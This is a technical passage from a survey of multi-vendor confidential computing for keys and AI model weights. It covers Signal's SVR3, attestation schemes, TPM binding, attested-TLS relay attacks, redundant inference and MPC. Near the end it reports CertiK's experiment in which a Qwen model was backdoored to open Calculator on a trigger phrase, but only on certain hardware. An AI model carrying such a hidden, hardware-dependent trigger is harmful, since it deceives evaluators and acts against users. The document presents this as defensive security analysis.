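When the app stores a secret, it sets a usage limit, u. Each domain counts the requests it answers for that user and deletes k after u of them, whether or not the guesses were correct. The app can reset the count by storing the secret again.

With n domains, the system answers at most nu requests. Each guess uses t + 1 answers, so an attacker gets at most ⌊nu/(t + 1)⌋ guesses, where the brackets mean rounding down. Signal's design has n = 3 and t = 2, so if u is 10, the attacker gets at most 10 guesses. That gives a 0.1% chance of finding a random four-digit PIN, though the chance is higher for the many people who choose predictable ones. A 2-of-3 scheme (t = 1) would allow 15 guesses, because each guess would need only two answers and the attacker could vary which two domains it queried.

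Connell and colleagues state this bound for an attacker who has compromised up to t domains, but their proof assumes that every domain enforces its limit. If the attacker controls one domain in the 2-of-3 scheme and can compute its answers without limit, each guess needs only one answer from an honest domain. The two honest domains give 20 answers in total, so the attacker gets 20 guesses instead of 15. In general, an attacker who controls t domains gets (n − t)u guesses. With Signal's settings, both formulas give 10 guesses, because an attacker who controls two domains still needs one of the third domain's 10 answers for every guess.

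An attacker who breaks all three domains can make unlimited PIN guesses. The secrets are still masked, so the attacker has to test PINs one by one, but a computer can try 10,000 almost immediately. A long passphrase would take longer to guess.

An attacker could break into the three kinds of enclave on different days. Connell and colleagues assume that nobody will break into all three between one rekeying and the next. At each rekeying, the app replaces the stored key material and the servers delete the old material.

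### Recovery needs all three domains

With t = 2, recovery requires all three shares, so one failed domain is enough to block it. Connell (2024) calls the arrangement "3-of-3" in slides for the paper.

Signal chose this deliberately. Its guide to the source code, *Secure Value Recovery Service v2/3*, says, "We'll happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one." Most users can recover from the loss of a domain because their phones still hold a copy of the secret, which the app can store again in a new deployment. The loss is permanent only for people who lose their phones before the app does this.

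Connell and colleagues say that a lower threshold of t = 1 might be reasonable if most cloud operators were honest. It would also require enclaves with no remotely exploitable flaws, which is a strong assumption given their record.

### Preventing an attacker from winding back the counter

The guess limit fails if someone can restore an older copy of the counter. Many enclave programs save encrypted data to disk and reload it after a restart. An operator can't read the saved file but can replace it with a copy from before the latest guesses, and repeat this after every batch of guesses. SVR3 prevents this by keeping its whole database in enclave memory and never writing it to disk.

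A server loses everything when it restarts, so Signal's production design keeps copies on seven servers in each domain. The servers keep the copies consistent using Raft, a widely used protocol in which they elect a leader, the leader adds each change to a numbered log, and the others copy it. A change becomes final once a majority of the servers have it.

Someone with physical access to a server can still attach a device between the processor and its memory chips and restore old memory contents. Ordinary Raft identifies a log entry by its position and the leader's term, not by its contents. If an attacker restores the leader's memory to a point before the last guess, the leader will write a new entry over the record of that guess, and the other servers will accept it.

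Signal's modified protocol adds to every log entry a hash computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If a leader has old memory, its hashes don't match the other servers' logs, so those servers reject its entries.

The attacker could also restore one server and then arrange an election among servers that never received the guess. An ordinary majority of seven is four, and two groups of four may have only one server in common. If that is the restored server, the second group has no record of the guess. Signal therefore requires more servers to agree. With m servers, of which an attacker might restore s, the group must have ⌊(m + s)/2⌋ + 1 members. For m = 7 and s = 2, that is five. Any two groups of five share at least three servers, so at least one of them still has a record of the guess. The larger group means that each domain can survive only two crashed servers instead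 of three.

The servers also confirm each entry twice. Once five servers have received it, they promise never to delete it, and they process the guess only after five have promised. Connell and colleagues used a formal model of the protocol to prove that restoring up to s servers can't undo a final entry.

An attacker might instead restore an old copy of only the memory that holds one user's counter. To detect this, each server keeps a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes whose top hash depends on every user's record and on the log. An old record doesn't match the current top hash, so the attacker would have to restore the log too, which the modified Raft protocol prevents. The implementation assumes that an attacker can only replace whole pages of memory. Some newer enclaves encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, which could allow finer substitutions. Connell and colleagues describe a defence that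 they estimate would add at most 36.6 milliseconds to a request, but they hadn't built it into the system they tested.

### Checking new code and moving to it

Signal has to update its enclave code to fix bugs, but an administrator who could install any code on the servers could install code that leaks the secrets. SVR3's enclaves therefore share data only with servers that have the same measurement. When Signal releases new enclave code, it starts a separate set of servers and includes the new measurements in an app update. The updated app takes the user's secret from the phone's storage, or recovers it from the old servers if necessary, and stores it on the new servers. An update takes about 90 days to reach nearly all users, so Signal has to run both sets of servers for that long.

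Outsiders can check the code before they trust a new measurement, but this is harder for AMD than for SGX or Nitro. The SGX and Nitro builds are reproducible, while the AMD build isn't, and its measurement covers an entire virtual machine. For AMD, Signal publishes the complete disk image and a script that checks it against the expected measurements. An auditor can confirm which image is running but has to search through an operating system to find out what it does.

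The core of the enclave software is about 8,800 lines of C++, and the same program runs in all three domains. A serious bug in it could defeat the purpose of using three vendors. Users also have to trust the Signal app, because a malicious version could record the PIN.

### Cost and speed

The paper's estimate of $0.0025 per user per year comes from Signal's staging system, a test version of the service with five servers in each domain and room for 10 million users. Renting those 15 servers cost $2,110 a month, or about $25,000 a year. The estimate excludes staff costs and applies only if the system is full. Signal's production design has seven larger servers in each domain and many more users to share the cost. Since the three domains cost almost the same, splitting the secret roughly triples the server bill, but the total is still very small.

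The recovery time of 365 milliseconds is the average Connell and colleagues measured for storing keys, and they report that recovery takes almost exactly as long. The test app contacted one server in each domain, with the servers spread across several regions. Waiting for the servers to respond took about 69% of the time, and attestation took about 30%. The cryptography itself is fast. A single SGX server with no other servers to contact responded in 1.47 milliseconds.

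The system had plenty of spare capacity. Signal plans for one request per second for every million users, or 10 per second for the staging system. In separate tests with three servers per domain, the slowest domain, Intel SGX, handled about 1,000 recoveries per second. Memory is the main constraint, though the amount needed is modest. With 100 million users, each server needed 18.5 gigabytes, or 185 bytes per user.

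### Guarding keys for AI

SVR3 could protect a user's AI data with very little change. A user could encrypt their private conversations with an AI assistant under a key that stays on their devices, and recover the key with a PIN after losing a phone. The new phone would combine the shares, outside all three clouds.

The key to a model's weights is harder to protect this way, because no person types in a PIN. Each domain would have to rely on the enclave's attestation alone, and limiting requests would help much less, because a single wrongful release is enough to lose the weights. The protections against restored memory would still help, for example by stopping an operator from bringing back a share that the developer has deleted. When the code is updated, the developer could check the new measurements and store the key again, as the phone does in Signal's system.

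A developer could also use forward secrecy tokens, as Signal does, mixing a different token into the key for each encrypted copy of the weights and deleting the token when retiring that copy. A thief who had kept the old file and later stole the developer's long-term key still couldn't decrypt the file.

SVR3 only stores and returns small, rarely needed secrets. It can't run a model. Its domains never exchange data, which they would have to do constantly to compute on shares together.

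Three domains also give little protection if they all accept the same forged attestation. If each domain checks only an Intel signature, a thief with a certified Intel signing key could collect all three shares.

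## Requiring attestation from more than one vendor

When three vendors' chips guard the key to a model's weights but all accept one vendor's attestation, an attacker who can forge that attestation can get the key. If that vendor is Intel and an attacker has a 0.1 probability of obtaining a certified Intel signing key, the probability that the weights leak is at least 0.1, even if the probability of breaking into all three key holders is only 0.001.

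The obvious remedy is for key holders to require evidence from more than one vendor. How much this helps depends on what each vendor's evidence covers.

### Two meanings of composite attestation

Engineers use the term "composite attestation" for combined evidence from several chips, but it covers two arrangements with very different security.

The usual multi-vendor setup in confidential AI is a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The processor signs a report about the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report about its own firmware and settings. An attacker who can forge only the Intel report can run an ordinary program, connect it to a genuine GPU in confidential mode, and submit the GPU's real report with the forged one. The program then receives the weights before the GPU does. An attacker who can forge only the NVIDIA report can attach a device that imitates a protected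 GPU, and the genuine virtual machine will send it the weights.

Two chips from different companies can sign statements about the same fact, such as which software started on the machine. The security company Distrust plans this for EnclaveOS, its operating system for enclaves. The verifier would "assume compromise unless they both agree" on the measurements.

| | Evidence about different parts | Evidence about the same fact |
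|---|---|---|
| Typical pair | Processor and GPU | Processor and separate security chip |
| Forgeries an attacker needs | Either one | Both |
| Attacker's chance, if each forgery has a 0.1 chance | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Can a leak from one chip expose the running model? | Yes, from either | Yes, from the processor |

The last row shows a limit of any rule about attestation evidence. Distrust concedes that using several kinds of processor doesn't keep data confidential if the data is on one that leaks. EnclaveOS supports only Amazon's Nitro so far, so its two-vendor check is still planned.

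Intel and AMD can't both sign for the same enclave, because an enclave runs on one company's processor. A service might accept either an Intel or an AMD enclave so that it can run on both kinds of server, but that makes forgery easier, because an attacker can target whichever vendor is weaker. If the attacker has an independent 0.1 chance of forging each vendor's attestation, the chance of forging at least one is 0.19.

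### A key-release rule with several approvals

Suppose a developer has split the key to a model's weights 3-of-3 among key holders on three vendors' chips. An enclave on a server with an Intel processor, an NVIDIA GPU and a separate security chip asks for the key. A careful release would go like this:

1. Each key holder sends the enclave a fresh random number as a challenge.
2. The enclave generates a new key pair for this request. It hashes the public key together with all three challenges to get one value, h.
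3. The enclave requests signed evidence from the processor, the GPU and the security chip, and gives h to each of them to include in what it signs.
4. The enclave sends the full set of evidence to every key holder.
5. Each key holder recomputes h and looks for it in all three pieces of evidence, then runs the usual attestation checks for each vendor.
6. Each key holder that is satisfied encrypts its share to the enclave's public key. The enclave combines the three shares.

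As in an ordinary key release, the challenges prevent replays and the public key keeps intercepted shares unreadable. Each key holder has to do its own checks. If the others relied on one key holder's result, an attacker who controlled that key holder could obtain every share.

Adding key holders and requiring signatures from more vendors protect against different attacks. An attacker can either corrupt enough key holders or deceive honest ones, and the key leaks if either succeeds. With the same invented probabilities as before, and assuming independent failures, the chance of corrupting all three key holders is 0.001. If the key holders rely on one vendor's signature, the total chance of a leak is 1 − 0.999 × 0.9, or about 0.101. If they require two independent signatures for the same fact, it falls to 1 − 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.011. Adding a fourth key holder instead would barely lower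 the 0.101.

Finding h in all the evidence proves that the chips signed it for the same request, but not that they are in the same machine. A security chip normally signs whatever random number the caller supplies, and the caller could be forwarding requests from somewhere else.

### Adding a TPM

The separate security chip is usually a trusted platform module (TPM), an inexpensive component found in most servers. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM hashes this together with a register's current value and stores the result in the register, so software can add to the record but can't erase anything from it. On request, the TPM signs the register values and a random number, producing a signed statement called a quote.

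*MATEE* (2022) proposed using a TPM as a backup for Intel SGX, because researchers had already extracted SGX attestation keys. A forger would also have to get past a second certificate chain. The TPM must be a separate chip, however. Some computers implement it as firmware inside the processor, which makes both attestations depend on the same vendor.

*Proof of Cloud* gives the most detailed account of how to tie a quote to an enclave's attestation. Its purpose is to prove that an Intel enclave is running in a particular provider's data centre, and the provider certifies the TPMs in its own servers. The enclave uses a virtual TPM, a program on the host that behaves like the chip. In the version for servers that a customer rents whole, four links connect the two statements:

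- When the server starts, an Intel feature records the hypervisor and the virtual TPM in two registers of the physical TPM.
- The virtual TPM's signing key works only while those registers hold the approved values.
- The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key.
- The enclave puts a hash of the same public key in its Intel attestation.

The verifier checks that the hashes match, that both statements contain its random number, and that the software measurements agree. These checks are meant to stop an attacker who runs the enclave on a machine at home and forwards a quote from an honest cloud server. Comparing measurements alone wouldn't reveal the attack, because two servers with identical software have identical register values. The TPM's certificate identifies the server, and the hash of the public key ties the enclave to that server.

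The scheme is less convincing if the attacker has stolen a certified Intel key, because they could then put the hash of an honest server's public key into a forged attestation. The forgery would fail only if that server refused to produce a quote for the attacker. *Proof of Cloud* doesn't claim to cover this case, since its threat model assumes that Intel's keys are sound. It does claim that if the link to the TPM breaks instead, the user still has the protection of an ordinary enclave.

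The extra evidence takes time to produce. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites figures from the same project of about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM and 300 milliseconds for one from a virtual TPM. That would be slow for every prompt, but it hardly matters for a key released once, at start-up.

Two chains of certificates can also depend on the same processor. A design published by CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, puts the virtual TPM in a privileged part of the enclave's own virtual machine. A version is in production on processors from the Chinese company Hygon, and versions for AMD and Intel are in development. This placement protects the virtual TPM from the host, but if a processor flaw exposes the enclave's memory, the attacker can read the virtual TPM's signing key too. CNCF lists "vendor neutrality" among the benefits, which is fair for the certificates,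 since a third party can issue them, but the secrecy of the signing key still depends on the processor's vendor.

When a TPM is combined with an enclave, the two sometimes attest to different facts. *CCxTrust* (2024) combines them on AMD servers, where each chip measures different layers of the system. A user therefore has to trust both chips, much as with a processor and a GPU.

The TPM can't confirm that the processor keeps its memory secret in any version of this scheme. It sits outside the processor and receives only the hashes that software sends it. It has no access to the unencrypted data in the processor's caches and can't detect whether hidden microcode is copying that data somewhere. A processor with a backdoor would start the right software, send all the right hashes and leak the weights anyway. A more powerful second chip wouldn't prevent this, because it would have to rule out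 every route by which information could leave the first, including routes that the designer had hidden. According to *Proof of Cloud*, the virtual TPM adds nothing to the integrity of the enclave itself.

### Comparing measurements and keeping a log

Users of a service spread over several vendors' enclaves also need evidence that every enclave runs the right software. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) designed a way for users to audit that software. They wanted a single company to be able to deploy such a service, because recruiting independent organisations to run the servers is slow and expensive.

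In one design, the developer runs one trust domain without secure hardware and puts the others in TEEs, ideally of different types. A user's software asks each domain for the hash of its current code and the hashes of all earlier versions. If the answers match and at least one domain is honest, the user has the correct hash. Auditors can then compile the published source code and check that its hash matches.

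Software updates complicate this. A TEE normally measures a program when it loads it, and existing TEEs have no way to replace the program while keeping the data it was working on. Dauterman and colleagues therefore load a small, fixed program that never changes, and the attestation covers that program. It accepts the developer's application as input and handles an update as follows:

1. It checks that the developer signed the new code.
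2. It tells users the hash of the new code before running it.
3. It adds the hash to an append-only log, in which every entry depends on the one before, so nobody can quietly remove an entry.
4. It runs the new code in a sandbox, a software barrier that keeps a malicious update from altering the log or suppressing the notice.

Comparing the code hashes from each domain catches a developer who installs different code in one of them. If the developer installs the same malicious code in every domain, the hashes match but remain in the log, and auditors can demand the corresponding source. The user also gets proof of the misbehaviour that anyone can verify.

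Comparing hashes works less well against a chip vendor. An attacker who has broken one type of TEE can make a domain that relies on it report the expected hash while running different code, so the user still sees a match. The secret's safety then depends on the remaining domains, as it would have without the comparison. Dauterman and colleagues also say that a developer could hide a backdoor in published code that auditors would find very hard to detect.

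They measured the overhead with a program that produces one domain's part of a joint signature.

| How the program ran | Time per request | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the server | 10.2 ms | – |
| In the sandbox | 14.9 ms | 46.1% |
| In the sandbox, inside a TEE | 15.8 ms | 54.9% |

The sandbox accounts for 4.7 of the extra 5.6 milliseconds. Dauterman and colleagues suggest that future hardware could directly separate the fixed program from the application, which would remove most of the added time. They ran the test on a single Amazon server with a Nitro enclave, so the figures don't show how the design performs across several vendors. A large model would also be far more demanding than a signature, and its GPU couldn't run inside this sandbox.

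The key holders for a model's weights can use such a log even if the model itself runs outside the sandbox. They could refuse to release key shares to a new version of the software until its hash had been in the log for, say, a week, which would give auditors time to object. Without this delay, the log would reveal a wrongful release only after the thief had the key. For very sensitive applications, Dauterman and colleagues suggest that the developer consider giving up the ability to update the code at all, although the developer could then no longer fix security bugs.

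### Pinning and logging chip certificates

Comparing measurements won't catch a vendor that certifies a false signing key, because whoever holds the key can put the correct measurement in a forged report. Catching the vendor requires checking chips and keys against a separate record of which ones are genuine. This check is called pinning.

Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, checks that an attestation comes from a chip the server's owner has registered. When installing a server, the owner reads the processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate containing it. A verifier first checks the attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in the vendor's evidence with the one in the owner's certificate. The extra check took 5.2 milliseconds for Intel TDX and 5.5 for SGX. TEE Anchor also supports AMD's chips and Arm's forthcoming equivalent, which Sakurai had to test on an emulator.

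Checking the chip's identifier against the owner's list stops a thief who extracts the signing key from their own server at home, because Intel's certificate ties that key to a chip that isn't on the list. Intel, or somebody with Intel's root key, could still get past the check by issuing a certificate that combines a listed identifier with a new key. TEE Anchor would accept that certificate because it compares only the identifiers. Sakurai decided against pinning the keys because they change with every firmware update, which would make the list hard to maintain.

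Key holders worried about the vendor should probably accept that extra work. A fleet of 1,000 servers with four firmware updates a year would need 4,000 new entries annually, which software can easily manage. The owner would have to read each new key from the server, since downloading it from the vendor would mean trusting the vendor. If a certificate later appeared with the same chip and firmware version but a different key, the key holders would refuse it and have evidence against the vendor.

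A public log could extend this protection to people who don't own the servers. Web browsers rely on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that exposes certificates issued for a website without its owner's knowledge. *Proof of Cloud* proposes a similar registry for TPM signing keys, so that verifiers can spot duplicates. If key holders also rejected any chip certificate that wasn't in a public log, a vendor would have to publish a false certificate to use it. The owner of the real chip could then find it by searching for the chip's identifier. A certificate for an invented chip would be harder to notice because no owner would be searching for it, so the key holders would still need a list of approved chips.

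If the cloud provider keeps that list, a dishonest provider can add any machine it likes. Sakurai describes a registry run by the Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members can inspect machines in person and approve new entries by majority vote. As Sakurai notes, this is more expensive than letting each owner sign its own certificates, but a registry controlled by several organisations seems better suited to a system meant to avoid trusting any one company. Providers that use AMD's alternative signing key, which identifies the provider but hides the individual chip, would have to stop using it before anyone could pin their chips' keys.

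Neither pinning nor logging can detect a vendor that has kept a copy of the chip's secret. According to Sakurai, the vendor knows either the signing key or the secret from which the chip derives it. The vendor could therefore sign a false attestation with the genuine key, and there would be no second certificate to find. Sakurai notes that some hardware lets the owner, when installing a machine, reset information that could be used for forgery. This may help against copies made in the supply chain, but the owner still has to trust the vendor, which designs the reset.

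### Relying on a vendor's verification service

Many companies send attestation evidence to a service such as Microsoft's Azure Attestation or Intel's Trust Authority, which checks it and returns a signed verdict. If three key holders all use the same service, an attacker who controls it can obtain all three key shares without forging any chip's signature.

The key holders can avoid this by checking the signatures themselves. Distrust's comparison of the main technologies finds that verifiers can check Intel, AMD and Nitro attestations offline with saved certificates, though they still have to trust the vendor's root key. Checking locally is also quick. Sakurai's percentages imply that a local check of an Intel TDX attestation took about 14 milliseconds, while an SGX check through Microsoft's service took about 122, presumably mostly on the network. The two tests used different machines,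 so the comparison is rough.

Even a local check needs current information from the vendor, including its list of revoked certificates. For NVIDIA's GPUs, it also needs the reference values for the firmware. A vendor could leave a stolen key off the list it sends to one customer, or give that customer reference values for malicious firmware. Key holders can make this riskier for the vendor by downloading the files separately and comparing them before releasing anything. The comparison won't detect false values if the vendor sends the same ones to everyone.

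### Attested connections that end at the wrong machine

Valid evidence does little to protect the user's data if the data then goes to a different machine. Most data travels over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds the enclave's attestation, so that the user's software can check that the connection ends inside the right enclave. In 2026, researchers published two kinds of attack on attested TLS.

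*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines protocols that send the attestation in place of the usual certificate. The user's software can verify that it has reached a genuine chip with the expected software, but not whose machine it is. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to another machine running the same software. This is dangerous if the attacker owns that machine and has tampered with its memory hardware. The paper reports such attacks on Intel's protocol and on a draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS.

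The second attack relays genuine evidence. The attacker sits between the user and the enclave, obtains an attestation from the enclave, and presents it on a connection that ends at the attacker's machine. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) uses ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, to analyse seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection during the handshake. The methods use random numbers from the client, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, or some combination. None of the seven ties the attestation to the key that encrypts the user's data.

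How serious this is depends on how easily the attacker can also get the enclave's temporary TLS key. The official vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, describes an attacker who has extracted it. Sakurai argues that, with a well-designed protocol, only a physical attack could expose the key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply, in effect, that a bad random number generator could also expose it, and they point to AMD processors that sometimes returned poor random numbers while reporting success. Their position seems stronger, because ordinary software inside the enclave creates the key, and Sakurai reaches the opposite conclusion only by setting aside software bugs.

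Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the flaw lies in one way of attaching attestations to connections, and that the chips' root of trust is unaffected. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product built on a different method, but the point is correct, because the relay attack doesn't require forging a chip's signature. A system that relies on several vendors would still be vulnerable if it used the faulty protocol, which would fail on Intel, AMD and Nitro alike.

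The flaw affects real AI services. Three makers of confidential computing software, Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys, have published security notices about it. In September 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still listed Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system as vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta system as WhatsApp's Private Processing.

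The researchers solve this by finishing the handshake first and attesting afterwards, using a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. The toy curve from earlier shows why this works. The user's software picks 3 and sends 3·G, while the enclave picks 5 and sends 5·G. Each side multiplies the point it receives by its own number, so both get 15·G. Suppose an attacker sits in the middle and uses 4 on both sides. The attacker then shares 12·G with the user and, with the enclave, 20·G, which equals 3·G because multiples repeat after 17. The enclave's attestation commits to a value derived from 3·G, but the user's software checks for one derived from 12·G, so it rejects the connection.

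Usama and Tiru (2026) presented a version of this to the IETF that leaves the TLS handshake unchanged. The server still proves its identity with an ordinary certificate, which deals with diversion. It then sends its attestation over the established connection, using an existing mechanism called exported authenticators. The charter of the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* working group calls for ordinary server authentication alongside attestation, allows for fresh evidence on each connection, and commits the group to formal analysis while it writes the standard. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026. A successor that provides for attestation during the handshake, and optionally again afterwards, was still under development in September.

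Another proposal, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), keeps attestation in the handshake but puts different data into it, a hash of the enclave's point for that connection (5·G in the example). An attacker who relays the attestation has to use the same point but doesn't know the number 5, so can't work out the encryption key. This wasn't one of the seven methods in the ProVerif study. However, the proposal uses only public data, and Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues maintain that preventing relaying requires a shared secret.

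The key-release rule described earlier avoids most of the problem, because it doesn't depend on TLS to keep the shares secret. Each key holder encrypts its share to the public key in the evidence, so an attacker who relays the messages gets only ciphertext. If the enclave's private key leaks, the attacker can read the shares, so the enclave should use each key pair for a single request and then delete it. Users can similarly protect their prompts by encrypting them to a key in the attestation before sending them over TLS.

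## Running the model when no single vendor is trusted

Once an enclave has combined its key shares and decrypted a model's weights, the weights and every prompt are in plaintext inside one processor and one accelerator. A failure at either chip's vendor can expose them. Requiring more vendors to approve the release of the key wouldn't prevent this, because they lose control of the key once the enclave has it.

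Encrypting the accelerator's memory doesn't solve the problem either, because the GPU's arithmetic units can only multiply unencrypted numbers. NVIDIA's B100 reportedly encrypts its memory, while *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes the memory of the B300, a GPU of the same generation, as protected by a firewall and not by encryption.

A developer who trusts no single vendor has three main options. The first is to accept the exposure and run ordinary confidential inference after several vendors have approved the release. The second is to run the model on two vendors' chips and compare the answers, which catches tampering but exposes the prompt to more companies. The third is multi-party computation (MPC), in which several machines compute on secret shares. Only MPC keeps the prompt from every vendor while the model runs.

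### Ordinary inference after a multi-vendor approval

Multi-vendor approval does not change the running model's chance of exposure, which is still 0.19 if the processor and GPU vendors each fail with probability 0.1.

The developer could reduce that to 0.1 by leaving out the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* tested this by running Meta's Llama 2 models entirely on Intel processors. The version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) lost 4 to 7% of its throughput inside Intel's TEEs. It still produced each word in well under 200 milliseconds, which is roughly how long people take to read one. The 70-billion-parameter version didn't fit in one processor's memory, and it took longer than 200 milliseconds per word when spread over two processors. Today's largest models have around a trillion parameters, so they are hard to run without a GPU.

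How much protection slows a model on GPUs depends heavily on the software that serves it. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on four B200 GPUs and lost about 1.5% of its throughput. Yin and Wang lost 13 to 27% on the B300 with the same kind of Intel and NVIDIA protection. Both teams found that the GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down, and that most of the delay on a single GPU comes from the encrypted connection between the processor and the GPU.

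Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds each time the processor submitted a job to the GPU. Their test program submitted about 181 jobs for each token (a word or word fragment) that a model would generate. Submitting the jobs one at a time made each step 2.4 times slower than without protection, but bundling them cut the penalty to 4%. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of their lost performance by changing one scheduling setting. Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. Still, the teams agree on the cause, which makes the 4% penalty believable for well-tuned software.

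On servers with many GPUs, the approval can also leave out part of the system. Yin and Wang note that the host operates the switches connecting the B300s, and that the customer's attestation covers neither the switches' control software nor the routes it sets up. Adding key holders doesn't fix this, because they can't check parts that the attestation omits.

### Running the model twice and comparing the answers

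Flight computers run the same calculation on several processors and compare the results, because a faulty processor is unlikely to give the same answer as a sound one. A user could similarly send a prompt to two servers built from different vendors' chips and reject the answers if they differ.

Suppose two servers each have a processor and an accelerator, all four chips come from different vendors, and each vendor fails independently with probability 0.1. A server is compromised if either of its vendors fails, which has probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. An attacker must corrupt both servers to pass off a false answer, so the probability of tampering is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.036. But the prompt leaks if any of the four vendors fails, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.344. Compared with using one server, tampering is about five times less likely and exposure is almost twice as likely.

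Two servers can also give different answers even if neither has been tampered with. Chips store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,010. Different chips may group long sums differently. If two possible next words have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ completely.

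The user can avoid most false alarms by having the second server score the first server's answer, word by word, instead of generating its own. The user accepts the answer if the two servers' scores differ by less than a set tolerance. The tolerance has to allow for rounding differences between honest servers, so an attacker can make small changes within it without being detected.

Attackers can use rounding differences as a trigger. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes an experiment by the security company CertiK. Doubling 2⁻¹³⁰ gave zero on an Apple MacBook and 2⁻¹²⁹ on a server with an NVIDIA A100 GPU. CertiK trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour that depended on this difference. When the user typed "hello Mr Andersen", the model opened the Calculator app on the MacBook but replied politely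 on the server.

Comparing the two machines' answers would expose this backdoor, which is an advantage of using different hardware. Comparing only intermediate numbers might miss it, because no practical tolerance would flag a difference of 2⁻¹²⁹. If the machines' answers differed, the user wouldn't know which one to trust. A third machine could break the tie, but its vendors would see the prompt too.

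Checking part of the work takes less computation than repeating all of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system in which the provider runs the model on ordinary accelerators and records the numbers that pass between blocks of layers. The provider sends the client hashes of these records, so it can't change them later. The client picks some blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them and checks that the results match the records within a tolerance.

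Random checks are good at catching repeated cheating. If the client checks a random 5% of the blocks in each answer, an attacker who alters one block in each of 100 answers gets caught with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An attacker who alters one block in a single answer has a 95% chance of escaping, so random checks are a poor defence against a vendor that wants to deceive one user once.

An enclave can instead check every large multiplication. To check whether C is the product of matrices A and B, it picks a list r of random numbers, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. A wrong C will almost certainly fail. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes three million.

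*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapted this kind of check to rounded numbers. An Intel enclave checked the work of an unprotected GPU on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For 6,000-token prompts, the system began answering 2.6 to 3.4 times sooner than an earlier design that did more of the work in the enclave. The GPU's vendor could no longer falsify the arithmetic undetected, but Intel could, and the design does not hide the prompt from the GPU.

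A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without relying on an enclave, but producing one is slow. Jin and colleagues cite a system that takes up to 15 minutes for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model. The proof also doesn't hide the prompt from the machine that produces it.

### Multiplying numbers that no machine can see

In multi-party computation (MPC), the user's device splits the prompt into shares and sends one to each machine. The machines run the model on the shares and return shares of the answer, which the device combines. A developer who wants to hide the weights splits them into shares too. If every machine uses a different vendor's chips, no vendor has the complete prompt or the complete weights.

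The simplest shares are random numbers that add up to the secret, as in Myst. Take two machines that work modulo 17 and hold these shares:

| Secret | First machine's share | Second machine's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 11 | 9 |
| y = 4 | 6 | 15 |
| a = 5 | 8 | 14 |
| b = 2 | 12 | 7 |
| c = ab = 10 | 3 | 7 |

The machines can add x and y without communicating. The first machine adds 11 and 6 to get 0, and the second adds 9 and 15 to get 7. Their results are shares of 7, which is x + y. The machines can also multiply a secret by a number everyone knows without communicating, because each machine multiplies its own share.

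Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product of 11 + 9 and 6 + 15 includes 11 × 15 and 9 × 6, and neither machine has both of the numbers it would need for those terms. The machines therefore use a, b and c, which are random except that c = ab:

1. Each machine subtracts its share of a from its share of x. The results are 3 and 12.
2. Each machine subtracts its share of b from its share of y. The results are 11 and 8.
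3. The machines exchange these results and add them. They learn that d = x − a = −2 and e = y − b = 2.
4. Each machine adds its share of c, d times its share of b, and e times its share of a. The first machine also adds de.

The first machine gets 3 − 24 + 16 − 4 = −9, which is 8 modulo 17. The second gets 7 − 14 + 28 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17. Their shares add up to 12, the product of 3 and 4.

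The method works because x = a + d and y = b + e, so xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de, where c = ab. With the numbers above, that is 10 − 4 + 10 − 4 = 12. Because a and b are random and secret, d and e reveal nothing about x and y. Each set of a, b and c, called a Beaver triple, can be used for only one multiplication. If the machines reused a to hide a second input, the difference between the two values of d would equal the difference between the inputs.

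Someone has to supply the triples without revealing a or b to either machine. Many systems use a dealer, a separate machine that generates triples in advance and sends out the shares. The dealer never receives the prompt, but it has a, so if it also obtained d it could add the two to get x. The dealer must therefore not collude with either machine, and the machines must encrypt the messages in which they exchange d and e. The machines could instead produce the triples together, using slower cryptography.

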